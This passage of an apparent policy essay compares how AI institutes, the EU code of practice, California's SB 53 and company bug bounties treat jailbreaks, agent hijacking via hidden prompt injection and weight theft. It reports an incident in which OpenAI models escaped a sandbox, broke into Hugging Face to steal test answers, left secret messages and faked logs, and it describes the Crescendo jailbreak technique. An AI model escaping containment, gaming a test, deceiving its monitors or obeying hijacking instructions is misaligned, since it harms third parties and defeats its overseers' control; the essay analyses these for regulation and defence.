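Cavanaugh and Camilleri explain that the British institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, and relies on the companies' goodwill to test them before release. Its access can also depend on decisions made outside Britain. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

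Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to be useful in ways that depend less on early access. They suggest that it could help British AI testing firms grow, partly through Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes already use. It could also help the government decide what to require of such firms when buying their services. They add that this work would go beyond its remit as "a security research body" and require a political decision to widen its mandate. The security label does coincide with a real limit here, but the limit comes from the mandate, which ministers could widen without changing the institute's name.

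MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the wider problem in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November with the subtitle "AI safety and security". They called the institute's work invaluable but stressed that the institute "is not a regulator". They warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will show the institute a model before release or disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the two disagree about a model's safety.

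The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Officials have no agreed definition of acceptable harm, no statutory access to models and no power to halt a deployment. Companies have no duty to report incidents, and whistleblowers lack sufficient protection. Changing the institute's name back would not close any of these gaps. The MPs proposed several approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misusing models, and a framework of digital rights with remedies for the public. The digital rights framework might give someone like the rejected job applicant a way to seek redress that the institute does not offer.

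"AI safety" was back in official language when Burnham spoke to MPs on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham wanted countries to agree that people must be able to control AI, that developers must be open about risks, and that independent experts must be able to check their work. His fourth principle was that AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. This principle includes misuse, while the first is mainly about control over the models themselves. He gave the Security Institute the task of publishing details of new international standards, and offered its expertise to other countries to help ensure "the safety of frontier AI models".

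### The American renaming

The American institute was part of NIST, the standards agency whose catalogue of attacks includes "misuse enablement". Its future looked doubtful from early 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that governments should put growth ahead of AI safety regulation and Axios reported that the institute might soon lose staff.

Even so, the administration nearly kept the word. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that on 27 May Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke of a place where people could ask, "Is this a safe model?", and that he promised in the same remarks not to regulate. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a planned name that still included "safety". A source who had seen an early draft of the press release said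 the duties would be largely the same.

On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said such standards would no longer limit innovators. He did not say what the institute had censored. He also promised that the centre would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards", so he was rejecting one use of national security while relying on another.

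The U.S. Department of Commerce gave the centre tasks that covered both senses of security. It was to help write guidelines on the security of AI systems, which is system security. It was also to reach voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which is mostly public security. Much of this continued the work of the Safety Institute, which had drafted guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models and, with its British counterpart, had tested a model before release.

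The department also gave the centre tasks that had more to do with international rivalry: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign models, and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Nothing on the list addresses Kyle's warning about risks from the models themselves, although the centre has since published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

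Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more positive, welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The task list supports both readings, since the weapons tests look like continuity and the duty to oppose foreign regulation looks like the shift Carvao describes.

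### Jailbreaks in the DeepSeek evaluation

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models, which gave it an early chance to show what "secure" meant in practice. On 30 September 2025 it released its results for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the findings. The testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and federal agencies.

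The evaluators sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, which they judged the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

They also tested how AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, respond to hidden prompt injection, which NIST calls agent hijacking. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

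| Test | R1-0528 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered under a jailbreak | 94% | 8% |
| Relative likelihood of an agent obeying hijacking instructions | 12 | 1 |

The jailbroken request and the leaked email are thus both classed as security shortcomings of the model. But a shop that wants an assistant to answer its mail should worry more about the email result (the 12) than the jailbreak result (the 94%), while a police force might take the opposite view. NIST warns of possible risks to application developers, consumers and national security together, so readers have to work out who should worry about which result.

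The tests could have been called either safety or security tests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, which covers the same evaluation, lists "safety" among the fields tested. Its figures differ slightly from NIST's. It reports that DeepSeek gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models. The two sets of figures may cover different models or kinds of request, but both show a very large gap between DeepSeek and the American models.

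It is less certain how much of the gap comes from training. According to TechRepublic, the centre ran the models' weights itself rather than using the developers' online services. The weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public, so the testers must have reached those models through services that might add filters. The American models also included gpt-oss, which has public weights, but some of the difference may still come from the protections around a model. The result is a fair warning for a business that downloads DeepSeek and adds no protections, but it is weaker evidence about how well DeepSeek's engineers trained the model to refuse.

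A government can also learn little from a low jailbreak score about what a determined group could do with a downloaded model. In July 2026 the American centre reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was potentially more robust against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other open Chinese models it had evaluated. But NIST (2026) added that safeguards on open models, however robust, "can be circumvented when self-hosted". Someone with a private copy can retrain it. The score is more informative about people who use the model through a company's service.

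The full assessment of GLM-5.2 also describes how the centre models an attacker. Its staff had 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions (emails, calendar events and documents). For each model, task and hiding place, they picked the attack that worked best in a set of practice scenarios, then measured how often it succeeded in new ones. NIST explains that this imitates a real attacker, who would try several methods and keep the best. It brings the score closer to the worst case than to the average, as security researchers want.

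That way of thinking came before the new name. In January 2025, while it was still called the AI Safety Institute, the American institute published security research on agent hijacking. NIST concluded from the experiments that evaluations must adapt, because new attacks can reveal weaknesses in a system that withstands the old ones. The web page now credits the experiments to CAISI.

The DeepSeek evaluation also covered an area that the British government had told its institute to avoid. The testers scored the models' answers for political content and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This is close to a study of bias, but it could be done under a security heading because the department had asked the centre to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. The centre's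 task list does not mention political slant in American systems.

The evaluation also reflected commercial rivalry. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His enthusiasm helps explain why an official comparison included jailbreak resistance alongside prices, but it is no reason to doubt a gap as wide as 94% to 8%.

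### A third American name and a network with neither word

The American body changed its name again in 2026, for reasons unrelated to safety or security. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have complied unevenly and that some still wrote "AI" in December.

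NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost word for word the tasks of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre has continued similar work, apparently guided by those tasks rather than by its new name. The latest publications NIST lists for it include advice on handling incidents during training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring uplift, the extra help that a model gives someone attempting a task.

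The international group that both institutes belong to has also dropped "safety" from its name. Ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Canada and the European Union, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported the change. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed it to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The AI Security Institute describes its purpose as building internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do. By then the British member had "security" in its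 name and the American one had "standards", so a name about measurement probably suited them both.

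## European and Californian rules that use both words

Companies read a law to find out what it requires of them, which may not be clear from its heading. Two sets of rules from 2025, one European and one Californian, use both "safety" and "security" but treat some of the same events very differently.

The European rules are in a code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's "Safety and Security" chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Act describes these models as having "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has it if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting expected about five to 15 companies to qualify, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security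 Chapter*. Signing is voluntary, and the Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways.

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

### Jailbreaks and stolen weights in the European code

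The code puts resistance to jailbreaks under safety. In Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, companies promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". A fine-tuning attack is extra training that strips out a model's refusals. Companies can choose their own safeguards, and the code's examples include cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and giving access to vetted users first.

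Companies must also test whether these safeguards work. Their testers must try jailbreaks and be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the misusers the company is concerned about. In most cases, independent evaluators must test the model too, and the company promises not to retaliate against them if they follow certain rules. The company then sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report describes the safeguards and their limitations, and lists the topics on which the model should refuse.

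Theft of a model's weights comes under security. In Commitment 6, companies promise to protect their models and physical infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. They keep a register of every device that holds a copy of the weights, encrypt the copies, restrict entry to data centres and check the backgrounds of staff who could access the weights. A company can replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim.

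The security commitment is much more specific about the attacker. A company must be able to withstand at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. It must also guard against insiders, including AI models. To stop a model from copying its own weights to the outside, the company runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Someone who uses "safety" in the narrow sense would call a model's escape a safety failure, but the code lists the sandbox as a security measure.

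### What depends on the heading

A company doesn't have to follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than one the public can already download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model's weights. The exemption doesn't apply to the safety commitment, so the company must still make the model's safeguards resist jailbreaks. If the drafters had put jailbreaks under security, the exemption would have covered them too.

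Publishing a model's weights likewise ends the duty to keep them secret but leaves the safety commitment in force. That commitment is harder to meet once users can retrain the model. Under the code, companies should take their method of release into account, and withholding the weights at first is one suggested safeguard.

Both commitments apply only to systemic risks. Signatories must examine four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. They must also consider whether other dangers qualify, such as major accidents, hateful content and non-consensual intimate images. A systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant effect on the European market and be able to spread at scale, so a threatening letter to one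 neighbour would not qualify.

### California's critical safety incidents

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies this duty to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering. The Act doesn't specify which protections to use or mention jailbreaks, though a company could discuss jailbreaks when it describes its safeguards.

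California's law defines a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack may fall outside this definition if a person jailbreaks a model to get malicious code and then runs the attack personally, whereas the European code covers models that merely make such attacks easier.

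The Act has a separate definition for events that companies must report. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

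The definition therefore includes what engineers would call a security breach, but only if somebody is hurt. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most powerful model and nobody had yet been injured, this part of the definition would not require the company to tell the state. The European code would require the company to report the same theft within five days.

The same Act defines "critical safety incident" a second time, in its rules on whistleblowers. There, unauthorised access to weights also counts if it results in damage to property. This wider definition helps determine which employees the Act protects, because the protection covers staff responsible for dealing with the risk of such incidents. It doesn't add to what the company must report, so an event can be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower rules but not under the reporting rules.

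When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

### The four examples under the two texts

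The table adds a fifth case, stolen weights, to the four examples.

| Case | European code: prevention | European code: reporting | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Outside, unless the risk is systemic | If the user dies or is seriously harmed | Outside |
| Plain request | Outside: harm too small | Only if the neighbour's health is seriously harmed | Outside: harm too small |
| Jailbroken request | Outside: harm too small | As for the plain request, with an account of the jailbreak | Outside: harm too small |
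| Leaked email | Outside: the security commitment protects the model | Probably outside | Outside |
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Security | Within five days | Covered in the framework, but no report for the theft alone |

The European reporting rules cover much smaller harms than the rules on prevention. A company has 10 days to report a death to which its model contributed, even indirectly, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health, including mental health. A single fatal overdose could therefore require a report. In California, even many overdoses would probably not require one, because giving bad medical advice isn't one of the three ways a model can create a catastrophic risk.

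The law treats the two letters almost identically. If the neighbour suffered serious psychological harm, the European code could require a report in both cases. The jailbreak would change only the report's contents, because companies have to explain how anyone got around their safeguards.

The leaked email is the clearest security failure of the four, yet the European security commitment doesn't cover it, because that commitment protects the company's model and the stranger took a customer's email. The company might still have to report an infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, which could include privacy. But according to the law firm A&O Shearman, the Commission's draft guidance on a different group of AI systems limits such reports to significant, large-scale interference with rights. If officials read the code the same way, one person's email wouldn't be enough.

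If the user asked for instructions for a nerve agent instead of a letter, both texts would apply. The European company would need safety mitigations against such requests, and the Californian company's framework would have to address the risk. But if the Californian company's model gave the instructions, the company would generally have nothing to report until the resulting harm passed the catastrophic threshold. The Act also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than this kind of AI model.

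Anyone applying these texts has to find a duty, check whether the event meets its threshold, and identify the authority responsible. They do not have to decide whether a jailbreak is a safety or a security problem unless one of these steps depends on the label, as with the European exemption for less capable models.

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the labels and definitions in that framework can also help determine what the company is legally required to do. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against deception and sabotage by any model with a high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had breached the framework by releasing such a model without them. OpenAI had tied a safety measure to a security rating, so the rating could decide whether the measure was compulsory.

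### The Hugging Face breach

An incident in July 2026 tested both sets of rules. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards on two of its models to measure how well they could hack. The models escaped from their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. The break-in was a security breach for Hugging Face and a failure by OpenAI to control its own models. It wasn't content misuse, since nobody had asked the models to do it.

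Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report under the Californian definition. Three of the four kinds of incident it covers require actual harm that hadn't occurred. The fourth is deception, with an exception for deliberate tests. That exception probably didn't apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. But it was unclear from public information whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing, and it was even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in the same way, so the same doubt arises there.

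A state official, Jonathan Snow, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, the research group METR reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That strengthens the case for deception, though not necessarily for increased catastrophic risk. In September, the Office of Emergency Services still told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The hack fell outside the law because of the threshold, not because it was a cybersecurity incident. A theft of weights is also a cybersecurity incident, and the law covers it if someone is injured. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation anyway.

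Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the incident was reportable, according to Herbosch's (2026) *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed this one to the AI Office. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack, even if no one is injured. Companies that refuse to sign the code must still report serious incidents because the Act itself requires it, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out.

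The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and soon used them. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had broken into three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, the office may lack authority over such incidents, whether it classes them as safety or security incidents.

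### Proposals to widen California's definition

In August OpenAI said California should amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Arnold and Llerena want companies to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. They argue that a reporting law should help officials learn about danger before it causes mass harm, and that a state can reasonably ask for more reports if each is short. They would also let companies report less urgent events at regular intervals, so that staff could deal with an emergency before writing about it.

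Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules in September, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations, which are not yet law, include wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing, and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

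Newsom's office has defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated as threats change, but the annual review it provides for covers only which models and developers the law applies to. Legislators would have to amend the definition of a critical safety incident before developers had to report a theft of weights that caused no injury.

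## What bug bounties pay for and what they exclude

Companies also learn about failures through bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report product flaws that they have no duty to disclose. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft all run bounties that cover AI, but their public programmes don't normally pay for jailbreaks.

### How a bounty works

An outside researcher finds a flaw, writes down the steps that produce it and sends them to the company. Staff repeat the steps, check whether anyone has already reported the flaw, and judge how much damage an attacker could do with it. If the report is valid, engineers fix the flaw and the company pays the researcher, usually more for a more dangerous flaw. Researchers agree to keep the details private while the engineers work.

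This suits ordinary software well. Suppose a researcher notices that changing one digit in a shop's web address brings up another customer's invoice. The flaw is reproducible, because anyone at the shop can change the digit and see the same thing. It is distinct from other flaws, so staff will recognise it if a second person reports it a day later. It is also fixable, because an engineer can make the site check who is asking, which stops the trick for everybody.

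A jailbreak may have none of these qualities. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that works once may fail the next time. If two people use different wording to get a model to play a villain in a story, it is hard to say whether they have found one flaw or two. Repairs are also often incomplete. In a June 2024 blog post, Microsoft described Crescendo, a technique that steers a conversation towards a forbidden subject over several turns, and showed it being used to get instructions for a firebomb. Microsoft's safety filters now deal with that particular problem, but models are still susceptible to the technique, and people regularly find variations.

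OpenAI made much the same argument in the 2024 rules of its security bounty. It said safety problems in a model were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often needed substantial research. It directed people who had found a jailbreak, or had got a model to write malicious code, to a feedback form, and did not pay for these reports. OpenAI still promised legal protection to anyone who studied these problems within its rules.

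Companies also have to pay staff to check reports that turn out to be worthless. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting product reports in its bounty for open-source software. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, writes that automated submissions had risen sharply and many were invalid. That programme is separate from Google's AI bounty, but a company that paid for every rude chatbot reply would probably receive a similar surge of reports, since almost anyone can get a chatbot to be rude.

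### Google's three reasons

In October 2023, Google extended its bounty program for product abuse to cover flaws in generative AI. It offered rewards for reports of hidden prompt injections that changed a victim's account and of theft of a confidential model's exact weights. It excluded jailbreaks that people carried out in their own sessions and factual errors such as a wrong dose. It separately excluded harmful answers if the information was already available online.

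According to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024), researchers sent over 140 reports in the first year, and Google paid out more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, which is similar to the rate for Google's bounties as a whole. This suggests that outsiders could find fixable flaws in AI products about as reliably as in other software.

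Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out. First, a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Someone who coaxes an insult out of a chatbot, for example, may be the only person who sees it. Second, Google rewards whoever reports a flaw first, but its staff found it hard to write rules for deciding when two jailbreaks were the same. Third, a model might have infinitely many jailbreaks, so stopping them all might be impossible.

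They described another problem that affects every kind of AI report. Staff may be unable to reproduce a result even from a clear video of a model misbehaving, because closely related models respond differently and retraining can change a model's behaviour. Staff who fail to repeat a result can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the flaw appears "about once every hundred times". At that rate, a tester who tries 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). An attacker who automates 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one success. A flaw can therefore be hard for staff to confirm but still useful to an attacker.

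Most of these difficulties also apply to prompt injection, for which Google does pay. Attackers can word a hidden instruction in endless ways, staff may struggle to tell two versions apart, and either may work only some of the time. But the leaked email harms someone other than the attacker, inside Google's own product, where staff can see the damage. Engineers also have more ways to fix the problem. For example, they can make an assistant ask its owner before sending any email, however a stranger words the instruction. So the first reason, about the user's own session, explains Google's choice of what to pay for better than the other two do.

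Brown and Jaycox accepted that jailbreaks do real harm, and reported that researchers kept asking Google to include them in its bug bounty. Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to find objective ways to rate their impact and spot duplicates. The company therefore treated the exclusion as open to revision in 2024.

Google took a firmer line on content issues on 6 October 2025, when *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate AI bounty. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google did not think a bounty was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It asked people to report such issues through each product's feedback tools, with details of the model and the context, but would not pay for these reports.

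Google's new bounty pays most for attacks that change a victim's account or data, up to $20,000 in flagship products such as the Gemini apps. Attacks that leak sensitive data from these products earn up to $15,000. Extra payments can bring the total for a single flaw to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. SecurityWeek lists prompt injections among the exclusions, but Google pays for reports of attacks that use them to steal a victim's email, because the result of an attack matters more than the technique.

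Google still accepts reports of both abuse and security flaws in this programme. A single panel assesses each report under both categories and pays the higher amount, so a researcher loses no money if Google classes a flaw as "abuse" rather than "security". Google pays nothing for flaws it classes as "content".

Google's spending on AI flaws grew quickly under these rules, reaching a total of over $430,000 by October 2025. Much of the growth probably came from one invitation-only hacking event in Tokyo that April, where researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. The average was more than $5,000 a report, compared with roughly $360 in the first year.

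### OpenAI's safety bounty

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security bug bounty. It sought reports of problems that posed a real risk of abuse or harm, even if they did not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The two programmes' teams sort incoming reports together and can move them between programmes.

The new safety programme accepts reports of agent hijacking, as in the leaked email, though Lin, Sun and Shroff would call that a security failure. It also accepts reports of ways to evade account restrictions, suspensions or bans, a familiar problem for trust-and-safety teams. It excludes jailbreaks, even though Bengio and colleagues treat them as a safety matter.

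OpenAI excludes "general content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", such as those that produce rude language or information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. It may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The word "discrete" also appears in the 2024 rules, so OpenAI's bounty for safety problems kept the old test of whether engineers could fix them one at a time.

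To qualify for a bounty, an attack that hijacks an agent must work at least 50% of the time. This threshold makes reports easy to check, since a tester who tries such an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. It also excludes less reliable attacks that could still hurt many people. If a hidden instruction works on one assistant in a hundred, a criminal who emails it to 10,000 users of such assistants can expect about 100 victims.

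*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the 50% requirement far too strict because a flaw that appears in only one scenario can still cause great damage. The post also quotes OpenAI's more detailed rules, under which the company will accept attacks that work only sometimes if their impact is high and the researcher can show they are not flukes. These rules soften the requirement but leave researchers unsure what will qualify.

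According to the same post, OpenAI had rewarded only six reports by the time of writing, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The best guess in the post is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Narrow rules or a lack of publicity could also explain the numbers, and OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects.

The two programmes pay different amounts. Researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a safety report (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). In November 2026 OpenAI sharply raised its rewards for security vulnerabilities only (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT now earns a base payment of up to $30,000, four times the top safety reward reported in March, and an exceptional one can earn $172,000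 with bonuses. Researchers who find a flaw on the border between the two programmes now have a good reason to describe it as a security problem.

### The private biology programmes

OpenAI runs private bounty programs for one kind of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, in which a single technique defeats a model's safeguards across a whole class of forbidden requests. In July 2025 it invited experienced researchers to look for one in ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks, using a set of ten biological and chemical questions (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). It repeated the exercise for GPT-5 that September.

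OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several prompts. The single prompt had to work in a new conversation without triggering OpenAI's moderation. It earned the larger prize presumably because it is more dangerous, since its finder can pass it to someone with no jailbreaking skill, who can then use it for whatever they want to ask.

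OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize, $25,000, in April 2026 for a prompt that got past the model's safeguards on five questions. In July OpenAI made the contest an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000, starting with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

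### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft sends both kinds of report to its Security Response Center but rates only AI vulnerabilities by severity, as critical, important, moderate or low. A prompt injection that lets an attacker take another user's data is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if the victim has to click on something first.

Microsoft does not rate content problems. Its staff decide only whether a report is in scope for investigation, after considering how detailed the model's answer was, whether the information was available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model. The categories range from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "inappropriate language". They include unequal treatment of demographic groups, so a complaint about bias can reach Microsoft's security staff, even though Kyle told Britain's AI Security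 Institute not to focus on bias.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays researchers between $250 and $30,000 for vulnerabilities in the company's consumer assistant, provided the flaw can be reproduced on the latest version. Content problems typically earn nothing, and neither do prompt injections that affect only the person who typed them. People can still report a content problem on the website of Microsoft's security centre by choosing the label "AI derived harm". Google directs people to report such problems through a product's feedback button.

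Microsoft gave part of its reasoning in the 2024 blog post, where it argued that jailbreaks "should not have an incident severity of their own", because a jailbreak is a technique and the severity depends on what follows from it. This is sensible and matches the MLCommons distinction between a hazard and an attack.

The post's way of judging consequences is less convincing. It describes harmful content that only one user sees as an isolated incident of limited harm, and treats the event as more severe if other people see the content or the system acts on it automatically. This approach works for an insult, but the number of readers is a poor guide to the harm from weapons instructions, because one reader may be enough. The classification has no severity scale for content, so it offers no way to record this difference either.

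### Two reports at three companies

A researcher might send each company two reports, one on a prompt that makes a chatbot swear at its user and one on a prompt that draws out information, found in no public source, about making a biological weapon. Both prompts work every time, and the researcher has tested them only in a personal account.

Google treats both reports as content problems, so the researcher should send them through product feedback and can expect no reward. Google's exclusion of jailbreaks would apply to the weapons report, though its 2023 exclusion for answers already available online would not.

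OpenAI's public programme rejects the report about swearing because it matches one of the programme's examples of what it excludes. The weapons report is harder to dismiss because the information can't be found through a search engine, but it still describes a jailbreak. To qualify for the case-by-case exception, the researcher would need to show a direct path to user harm and suggest a discrete fix. That may be difficult because the likely victims of a weapon are not users, and the fix might require retraining the model. The same prompt could earn $50,000 if OpenAI had already accepted the researcher into its private programme and the prompt defeated the whole challenge. OpenAI might, at its discretion, pay a smaller award for a prompt that drew out only one dangerous answer.

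Microsoft's categories cover both reports, and the weapons report meets the condition that the information is "not readily available publicly". Staff would no doubt handle the weapons report more urgently, but formally both reports can only be classed as in scope, and neither would normally earn an award.

The table adds the leaked email for comparison.

| Programme | Swearing | Unpublished weapons information | Leaked email |
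|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Feedback tool, no reward | Feedback tool, no reward | Up to $15,000 before extras |
| OpenAI, public safety | Excluded | Excluded, with a possible exception | Up to $7,500 |
| OpenAI, private biology | Outside | Up to $50,000 if the jailbreak is universal | Outside |
| Microsoft | May investigate, normally no award | May investigate, normally no award | Up to $8,000 as manipulation of the model's response |

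These prices are strange if judged by possible harm. Every company pays for the leaked email, but only OpenAI has a programme designed to pay for the weapons information, and that programme pays only people admitted in advance. However, bounties are one of several ways to find flaws, and their prices partly reflect what a company can usefully buy that way. The table doesn't show how much each company spends on stopping weapons misuse through its own staff and hired testers.

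### Google's reasons against the jailbreak contests

Brown and Jaycox gave their reasons in December 2024. That August, a rival company, Anthropic, had already offered up to $15,000 for each new universal jailbreak that produced detailed answers about weapons or cyberattacks, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post.

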